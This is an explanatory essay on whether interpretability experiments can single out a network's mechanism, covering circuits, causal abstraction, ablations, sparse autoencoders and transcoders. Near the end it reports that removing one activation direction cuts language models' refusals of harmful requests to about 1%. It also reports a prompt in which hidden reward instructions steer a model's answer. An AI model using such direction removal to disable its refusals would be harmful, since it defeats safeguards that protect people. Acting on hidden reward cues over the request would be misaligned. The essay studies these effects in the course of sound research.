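Inserting a different sum into GPT-J can help decide between two accounts of how it adds, because they predict different answers. If two accounts predict the same result for every intervention, no such experiment can decide between them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether interpretability researchers' tests make a network's mechanism identifiable in this sense.

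### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody could list all the possible explanations of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for a program to check the candidates one by one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as

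XOR = (A or B) and not (A and B)

XOR = (A and not B) or (B and not A).

The program first searched for circuits by deleting units and connections in every possible combination, and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then listed the ways of reading each circuit's units as logic gates, and found 45,543 in all, or about 536 per circuit on average.

A single unit shows how the number gets so large. If its activation is A + B, a researcher who wants to read it as a gate has to decide which activations count as 1.

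| Inputs A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading if anything above 0.5 counts as 1 ("A or B") | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading if anything above 1.5 counts as 1 ("A and B") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both readings fit every activation, and there are more possible readings when a circuit has several units. An interchange intervention could rule some of them out. For example, this unit could be given its activation from (1, 1) while the network processes (0, 1), which would raise the activation from 1 to 2. If later units responded only to "A or B", the output would stay the same, because "A or B" is 1 for both inputs. A change in the output would therefore rule out that reading.

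The second search did use interchange interventions. For each of two XOR algorithms, Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of units that could represent the intermediate steps, accepting only perfect interchange accuracy. They found ways to match steps to units for both algorithms, 159 in total, so swapping activations did not show which algorithm the network ran, or where.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is one reason there are so many.

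These totals overstate how many different algorithms there are. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different units, and they count a circuit with an unnecessary connection separately from the same circuit without it. Someone who only wants to know the algorithm can ignore such differences. But two different algorithms succeeded, however the explanations are counted. In these experiments, choosing by simplicity never narrowed the explanations to one either.

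Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, forms a different circuit for the full network, so the problem also occurs in networks with more than a handful of units.

### Aligning a network with any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations to translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be any reversible function, a researcher can align any network with any algorithm for the network's task and get perfect interchange accuracy.

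The theorem has five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and the network must perform the task correctly. Every layer must keep all the information about the input and, for each possible output, must have some activations that would produce it. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable but acknowledge that some networks violate the ones about information and outputs.

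The three-number adder shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a network adds the first two numbers before adding the third, regardless of how the network actually computes the total. Because each input produces a different pattern of activations in a layer, the researcher can write a codebook that labels every pattern with the first number, the sum of the first two, and the third number. The pattern for (1, 2, 3) gets the label (1, 3, 3).

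Now the researcher swaps in the intermediate sum from (5, 9, 4), which is 14. The label becomes (1, 14, 3). No input has this label, since the second number would have to be 13, so the codebook can assign it to any unused pattern of activations. The researcher chooses one that makes the network output 17, and the swap succeeds. If the swapped sum had been 6, the label would have been (1, 6, 3), which belongs to the real input (1, 5, 3), and the network would have output 9 because it can add. Every swap succeeds only because the researcher designed the codebook that way.

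Sutter and colleagues next tested whether a program could learn such translations. They trained small networks to take two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. When the translations were rotations, an algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. With a flexible nonlinear translation, the same algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. It even reached over 80% interchange accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

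They also used the indirect-object task and the Pythia language models, a family of networks of different sizes trained on the same text. Interchange accuracy was 100% even when the networks were untrained. Untrained networks cannot do the task, so they do not meet the theorem's conditions, and the translation must have supplied the missing ability. A researcher who looked only at the score would have concluded that a random network contained an algorithm for finding indirect objects.

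No learned translation raised the score of one algorithm for comparing pairs much above 50%. On the indirect-object task, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not used in learning the translation. With rotations, by contrast, the score in a Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task.

Allowing only rotations therefore avoids the absurd results, but it assumes that networks store quantities linearly. That assumption helped with the Othello network, where changing the labels showed that an apparently nonlinear representation of the board was linear. It fails for some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which record a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. A researcher who allows only rotations may therefore miss a real mechanism, although allowing any translation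 would let them find whatever mechanism they looked for.

### Rocks, automata and generalisation

Philosophers encountered this problem long before there were large neural networks. In 1988 Putnam argued that, on a simple account of what it is to carry out a computation, any ordinary object carries out every computation. For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock's microscopic state is always changing, so someone could label its state at noon "red", its state a minute later "green", the next "amber" and the one after that "red" again. Under these labels, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the traffic light.

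David Chalmers replied that a computation also involves what would have happened under other conditions. If the traffic light has a button for pedestrians, it has to behave differently when someone presses it, and Putnam's labels don't specify what in the rock corresponds to that. Chalmers also required separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object. Interchange interventions test for something similar in networks.

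In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) read Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. A network aligned with an algorithm by a codebook responds correctly to every intervention on the algorithm's variables, so it seems to meet Chalmers's requirements too. They add that theorems such as Richens and Everitt's likewise put no limit on how complicated the translation may be.

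Some doubtful translations are less contrived than a codebook. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for comparing two pairs of objects. It computes whether the first pair matches, and it works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It never separately checks the second pair, but a researcher can tell whether that pair matches by checking whether the circuit's two results agree. Under this translation, the circuit aligns perfectly with an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. However, to change only the result for the first pair, a researcher has to rewrite the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer, not just change a value.

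Geiger and colleagues accept that such a circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives a researcher complete control over the algorithm's steps, but they deny that every implementation provides a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child uses a general method to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down, but a codebook won't cover arrows until somebody adds an entry for them.

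This is a good reply to the codebook, and Sutter's own test with new names supports it. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear translations helped predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. But the result of such a test depends heavily on which new inputs are chosen. Sutter's translations for untrained networks did well on fresh examples of the same kind and failed only when the names changed.

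Testing generalisation also cannot distinguish between two explanations that generalise equally well. Hipparchus's eccentric and epicyclic models predict the same future positions of the sun. If two algorithms give the same results for every input and every feasible swap, a researcher can reject the codebooks and still not know which algorithm the network runs.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a simple linear intervention can mislead, because it may produce its effect through a pathway the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens when researchers swap activity along a single direction instead of replacing whole units.

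A hypothetical network completes sentences with "Mary" or "John". One of its units, unit 1, is 1 when the right answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but later layers ignore it. Unit 2 would strongly affect the answer if it were active, but it is 0 on every ordinary sentence. Neither unit helps the network choose a name. A researcher runs the network on a Mary sentence and replaces some of its activity with activity from a John sentence.

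| What the researcher replaces | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the average of the two units | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The average of the two units is 0.5 on the Mary sentence and −0.5 on the John sentence. To replace the first value with the second without changing the difference between the units, the researcher has to lower both units by 1. This makes unit 2 active and shifts the answer towards John. The intervention uses information from unit 1 but changes the answer through unit 2, although the two units are unconnected in normal runs.

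Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in one MLP of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping activity along that direction lowered the score difference between the two names by 46.7%, while replacing the whole MLP's activity changed it by only 8%. The paper also notes that the edit need not be unnaturally large. In the example above, the two units together move a distance of about 1.4, which is less than the natural difference of 2 between the sentences.

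Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued in part that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That is a fair defence of using the direction to steer the network's answers, which it does, but it does not support the claim that the network normally chooses a name this way. Comparing the direction's effect with that of replacing the whole component is a useful check, but a mismatch is only a warning. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than replacing everything at its location.

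### Different circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues left open whether large networks also have many equally good circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for them in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, with other words in between. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture weighted by frequency. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each model in each of these five conditions, using new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

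The search removes connections one after another and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. In the largest network, two circuits found with words from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but consistent across all five networks, and someone who compared only the diagrams might have concluded that the networks copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

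Tests of what the circuits do suggested the opposite. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that the search had selected for only one condition to a core common to all five. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. Circuits from repeated searches on the same band performed almost identically on each other's test sentences. The common core also contained a high proportion of the heads that carry out the two-step copying mechanism found in much smaller transformers.

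To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In the six networks that used separate components for copying and recall, the tests showed that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest network, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the others' connections. They also replaced the activity at the end of one sequence with activity from another, and the output followed the new activity at least 94% of the time in the four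 larger networks, whichever bands the words came from. This shows that the network represents the answers in an interchangeable form, but it is weaker evidence about the steps that produced them, because activity late in a network may already contain the answer.

The study makes non-uniqueness seem less worrying than the XOR networks did. When a network can send the same information by several routes, a search has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps. Two circuit diagrams may then be partial descriptions of one redundant mechanism rather than competing accounts of it. But we cannot tell from a single diagram which of its connections the network needs and which the search happened to keep.

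### Switching off a neuron tests more than the neuron

Researchers "remove" a neuron by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its activation on another input, and this choice can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most.

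Setting all 12 neurons to zero reduced the network's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The reduction was similar on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the original 12 neurons help the network recall capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed.

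This is because these neurons' activations were almost constant. They were typically about 2.5 and varied by only 0.12 from one question to the next. Setting a neuron to zero therefore changed its activation about twenty times as much as changing the question did. The network relied on a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about the particular question.

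This illustrates Duhem's point that experiments test hypotheses in groups. The prediction that the answer will suffer depends on both the hypothesis that these neurons hold the name of the capital and the assumption that zero is the activation a neuron would have if it held no such information. Wiener's experiment on polarised light also depended on an assumption, about what makes light bright. In Yavuz's case, the prediction came true for a reason unrelated to capitals. The second way of removing the neurons exposed the problem because it relied on a different assumption.

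Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the method, which determines what happens to all the connections outside the circuit, matters for circuits too. The table shows how much accuracy their largest network gained when they added the connections selected for only one condition to the common core.

| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Gain on the same condition | Gain on other conditions |
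|---|---|---|
| Activity from an altered input | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |
| Average activity | 14.1 points | 9.3 points |
| Zero | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

When zeros replaced the activity in the rest of the network, the circuits in the three largest networks did hardly better than chance, although the same circuits did well when the replacements came from altered inputs. The choice of which connections to keep had an effect of similar size. When the test kept every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only those the search had chosen, the common core in the largest network appeared 85 percentage points more accurate. A claim that a circuit is enough for the task is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also says what the rest of the network was doing.

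Activations from other inputs are usually the more natural replacement, since the unit takes those values in practice. They are not neutral either, because mixing activity from two inputs can create a combination that neither would produce, as in the dormant pathway example. It is sensible to try several methods and trust a conclusion more if it holds under all of them.

In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step is to identify Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone made the network prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no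 neurons in common could each do so.

Such alternatives were more common when the network's original preference for the right answer was weaker. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a weaker preference and in 4 of the 13 with a stronger one. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. It is plausible, though, because many small changes can alter the answer when the preference is weak. Whether a group of neurons looks indispensable may therefore depend partly on how hard the question is for the network.

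### What a finite experiment can certify

A limited number of experiments can still establish some claims about mechanism. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims these are and how many experiments they need. They call a rule for deciding when to assert a claim a certificate if the chance of asserting the claim wrongly is at most α (commonly 0.05), whatever mechanism the network has.

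The central quantity is what they call the information distance, *D*\*. To find it, one considers every mechanism that would make the claim false and takes the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real mechanism. *D*\* is the average amount of evidence that one trial provides against this closest rival, if the researcher chooses the experiments as well as possible. He and colleagues prove that any rule certain to assert a true claim eventually must satisfy

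average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / *D*\*.

If *D*\* is zero, some rival produces the same results, or results as similar as one likes, in every available experiment. More data then don't help, because at any sample size the rule will assert the claim with a probability of at most α, even if the claim is true, and α is also the limit on how often it may assert a false claim.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of attention heads changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. If the true success rate is *p*, the closest rival is a network in which the rate is exactly 90%, and

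*D*\* = *p* × log(*p* / 0.9) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) / 0.1).

With natural logarithms and α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.

| True success rate | Information distance | Fewest swaps needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 180 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | 5,200 |

The claim is equally true in all three rows, but the experiment needed to establish it is over a hundred times as long in the last row as in the first. Near the threshold, the length grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the experiment about four times as long. When He and colleagues tested such claims in language models, they needed between 3.5 and 19 times the theoretical minimum.

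### Twins with the same behaviour

For an example with a distance of zero, He and colleagues constructed two systems of four units. The units in one system feed back into each other, while those in the other form a chain that passes information in only one direction. The two systems have exactly the same probability of each output for each input, provided that the researcher reads the output after two steps. But the first system has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. Integrated information measures how much a system's parts work as a whole, and one disputed theory identifies it with consciousness.

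Like Hipparchus's two arrangements for the sun, these systems are indistinguishable by one kind of observation, however often it is repeated. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them, giving odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. He and colleagues also prove that, for every system with feedback and any chosen delay, there is a one-way system that the same kind of observation can't distinguish from it. But each match holds only at that delay or for that kind of recording, so the result limits what particular experiments can show, not what experiments can show in general.

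Recording part of a system may not be enough to identify its mechanism. In a five-unit example with two hidden units, the recordings depended only on the product of the two units' reliabilities, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore gave the same data as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one hidden unit by hand once in each trial was enough to tell such cases apart. This is an advantage researchers have over astronomers, but it depends on being able to reach the unit that matters.

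Trained networks differ in similar ways. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were always right, so their answers could not show how they differed inside. The researchers looked for the smallest set of hidden units whose values, when swapped between sequences, carried the odd-or-even information with them in at least 90% of swaps. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

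### Why modest claims are easier to settle

He and his colleagues next applied the method to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were finding indirect objects, naming capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test they recorded a claim of the form "at most *k* heads are enough to carry the answer", and predicted how many swaps the proof would take. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps. The number of swaps fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims.

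Proving that some small set is enough takes only one example, even if dozens of other sets would work equally well. Those other sets may even make an example easier to find. Proving that no smaller set is enough means ruling out every smaller set, which took about a thousand swaps for single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for pairs. He and colleagues proved all 118 such claims that they tested, and in six of the sixteen combinations of network and task they could state the exact size of the smallest sufficient set.

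"This is the mechanism" is harder to establish than either claim, because it denies that any rival exists. If another set of heads does the job equally well, the claim is false. If two algorithms respond alike to every swap researchers can make, the distance between them is zero, and no number of swaps can establish which one the network runs. The existence of 85 circuits for XOR is compatible with a proof that some circuit of a given size computes XOR, but it means that a perfect score does not justify calling any one of them "the" circuit.

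The certified claims are also narrower than they may sound. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that three heads are enough to carry the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26. These results are compatible because three heads can transfer an already computed answer from one sentence to another, while the larger circuit includes the heads that compute it. Each certificate also holds only for a particular threshold, source of prompts and kind of swap. He and colleagues suggest using their method on learned directions too, but there it would certify how often a swap succeeds, not whether the swap activated a dormant pathway.

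They also certified a claim about refusal. Five of the language models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, but at most 1.4% after a certain direction was removed from their activations. It took no more than 200 live requests to prove that some such direction exists. The certificate does not rule out other directions whose removal would have the same effect, although He and colleagues write that refusals "depend on one direction", which could suggest that there is only one.

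Another modest question is whether two networks use the same algorithm, even if we don't know what that algorithm is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the task. They check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they find no consistent difference, they conclude that the two networks share an algorithm. Their score is 1 when the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison and 0 when they are completely distinct.

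They tested the method on 600 networks they had built to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted its members. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

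If the method is reliable, a researcher could study a small network and apply the result to a large one. But the method depends on knowing which components do not matter for the task, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this from published circuits. An error in those circuits, or a backup component missing from them, could make the variants differ in ways that affect the comparison.

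## Whether a tool that reconstructs a network's activity shows how the network works

The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads and neurons, which are parts of the network itself. Replacement models describe the network's activity in other units, which are meant to be easier to interpret. Even if a replacement model imitates the activity closely, the network itself may not work with those units.

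### Rewriting activations with a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, the latents, nearly all of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by a fixed vector of its own and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

loss = |activation − reconstruction|² + λ × (sum of the latents' absolute values).

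The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. After training, someone looks at the texts on which a latent is active and gives the latent a name, such as "legal language".

Reconstruction error alone cannot determine what the latents are, as a short piece of algebra in Joshi and colleagues demonstrates. Take any reversible way of remixing the latents, such as a rotation. Add the remix to the end of the encoder and its reverse to the start of the decoder. Then

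decoder(reverse(remix(encoder(activation)))) = decoder(encoder(activation)).

The new autoencoder gives the same reconstruction as the old one for every activation, so its error is the same, but its latents are different. If one latent stood for speech and another for music, each may now stand for a blend of the two.

The sparsity penalty is supposed to rule out such blends. Suppose a network processes sound, and speech adds 4 along one direction in its activations while music adds 4 along another. The table compares latents for speech and music with latents for their sum and difference, which are the same axes rotated by 45°. For simplicity, latents in the table can be negative.

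| Recording | Speech and music latents | Penalty (λ = 1) | Sum and difference latents | Penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 4, 0 | 4 | 2.83, 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Music only | 0, 4 | 4 | 2.83, −2.83 | 5.66 |
| Both | 4, 4 | 8 | 5.66, 0 | 5.66 |

The separate latents have the lower average penalty until speech and music occur together in more than about 41% of recordings, after which the blended latents do. At the crossover point, the two autoencoders have exactly the same loss, and more recordings of the same kind would not distinguish them. Which autoencoder has the lower loss therefore depends on which sounds the researcher collected, even though the network is the same.

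An autoencoder with a third latent could do better than either. It could use one latent for speech alone, one for music alone and the third for the combination, which would lower the penalties to 4, 4 and 5.66. A researcher would then find a latent for "speech with music" even if the network represented the combination only as speech plus music.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that sparsity is a useful guide but does not guarantee a unique answer. More varied data can help. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If those concepts vary enough, the autoencoder provably recovers them, except for their order and scale. But it cannot separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together in the data.

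### Readable latents in networks that have learned nothing

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually get a language model to describe them and then score the descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything.

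They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same networks with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, either throughout the network or everywhere except in the vectors that represent tokens. As a control, they also fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared.

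A language model described 100 sampled latents from each autoencoder, based on passages on which each latent was active. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest network. Measures of reconstruction error were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

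A random network still gives each token a consistent vector and passes it along in altered form, so an autoencoder can find latents that detect particular tokens. One latent from an untrained network was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. Another, from a network with randomised weights, picked out "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Latents like these are easy to describe, and the descriptions predict their activity well.

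Heap and colleagues did find a difference between autoencoder latents in trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents responded to many different words with a common theme. In random networks, latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. The usual average score didn't show this difference.

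Other experiments had separated trained networks from random ones more successfully. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores distinguished the two for one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts are rare and line up with particular words. They also note that a random network preserves structure already present in the text, a simple computation which an autoencoder may describe correctly. A high score can therefore reflect the structure of the text instead of anything the network has learned, and a researcher has to compare the trained network with a random one to tell the difference.

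### Replacement models and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point in a network. Researchers use a transcoder to describe what a layer does. It predicts the layer's output from its input through a set of sparse latents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied the method to the "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small, which leads the model to predict a second year later than the first when it completes a span of years.

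Replacing all of a network's MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model of the whole network. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its points are the prompt's tokens, the active latents (usually called features) and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each point contributes to another. A feature with an activation of 2 contributes 1 to a later feature if the connection between them has a weight of 0.5. Contributions can be calculated this way because, once the attention patterns are held fixed, features influence one another only through weighted sums. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as searching first for features and then for the circuits through which they interact. The two-path account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds came from such graphs.

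There are several ways to measure how closely such a replacement agrees with the original. One is the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces. Another is to insert the reconstruction into the network and see how much worse the network becomes at predicting text:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5, and the loss with zeros in place of the activations is 12. The reconstruction then scores 95%, but zeros do so much damage that almost any replacement would score well. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, roughly estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a language model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda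 agreed with the general point but replied that the right curve for converting losses into computing power is hard to find.

An attribution graph for one prompt can match the network's output exactly, because researchers add error terms that supply whatever the transcoders missed. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. A better test is to change features in the original network and compare the effects with the graph's predictions, as Anthropic's researchers did for their account of addition.

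### A transcoder that memorises what the network calculates

Chris Olah of Anthropic constructed a case in which a transcoder reproduces a layer's output by a different mechanism. In Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, the original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It does so with two units per number:

|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

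Olah's transcoders found these same units when the training inputs were random, with many zeros. Olah then repeated one input, *p*, in the training data. It has 1s in the first three places and 0s everywhere else. When *p* made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent with no counterpart in the original network. This latent recognised *p* as a whole and produced the entire answer at once.

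A small version shows what goes wrong. Consider only the first three numbers, call them *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and leave out negative inputs, which would need further latents. Olah's formula for the extra latent has two adjustable constants. With values of 2 and 5, it becomes

memory latent = max(0, 2 × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − 5),

and the decoder adds its value to all three outputs. On *p*, it equals 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. The ordinary latents must now stay inactive on *p*, and Olah found that they had shifted to do this. One way is for the first to become max(0, *x*₁ − ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₃), with the other two changed to match.

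| Input | Output of the network | Output of the transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.8, 0.85, 0.85) |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.8, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

If nearly all the training inputs resemble the first two rows, this transcoder has almost no error. It is also sparser than the correct one, because it uses one latent for *p* instead of three. Training therefore favors the wrong mechanism. Olah found that the memory latent appeared when the product of *p*'s repetition frequency and the strength of the sparsity pressure was high enough.

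In the third row, when the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, only the first output of the real network changes, but all three of the transcoder's outputs do. As a remedy, Olah added a penalty for such differences in how outputs respond to small input changes. It removed the memory latent, but the ordinary latents stayed slightly shifted. Olah calls the work preliminary and doesn't recommend matching responses exactly in real networks, where neurons may carry several features at once and their responses would include effects not worth reproducing.

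Olah also points out a limit on how far a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the network's. The transcoder has to match the network's activity after every layer, much as if two sorting programs had to produce the same list after every step. Selection sort could not be mistaken for merge sort under that rule, because their intermediate lists differ.

### A replacement that skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic developed to keep its graphs small, follow a looser rule that lets a feature found in one layer write directly to all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this design on a hand-built network with four inputs and two layers. The first layer compares *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, and the second uses the results to determine whether both pairs differ.

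The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's activity on all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four of them matched the four inputs that give "yes" and wrote the final answer directly. The real network fails when its second layer is disconnected from the first, so a graph of this transcoder would wrongly suggest that the network answers in one step.

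The sparsity penalty encourages this mistake because letting an already active early feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature in a later layer adds a good deal. When the same researchers looked for signs of this in real language models, they found that nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs for Gemma-2-2B came from features in the first two layers, whereas separate transcoders for each layer gave contributions spread evenly through the network. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows Gemma's true circuits, but it is still worrying for anyone who uses such a graph to decide whether a network works out an answer in stages or has memorised it.

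### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, replace the list of latents with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from this text alone. Both are trained to make the predicted vector match the original closely, and the score is R², the share of the activations' variance that the predicted vectors explain.

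Since only the match counts, the text need not be readable. In early trials, some verbalisers wrote gibberish from which the reconstructor could still recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages the activations came from. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and training for reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably not relying on a code hidden in the choice of words.

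The descriptions also became more informative during training. On five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, performance generally improved, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, it rose from 83% to 86%.

Editing the descriptions gave evidence about causes. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the network's activations. When the added vector was large enough, the network usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the researchers judged the edit successful only about half the time.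 This supports the claim that the network had planned its rhyme, although an edit that mentions a mouse might simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoids that problem. A prompt asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions said even numbers would earn a reward, and the network usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, though the edit did not mention any particular number. But the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

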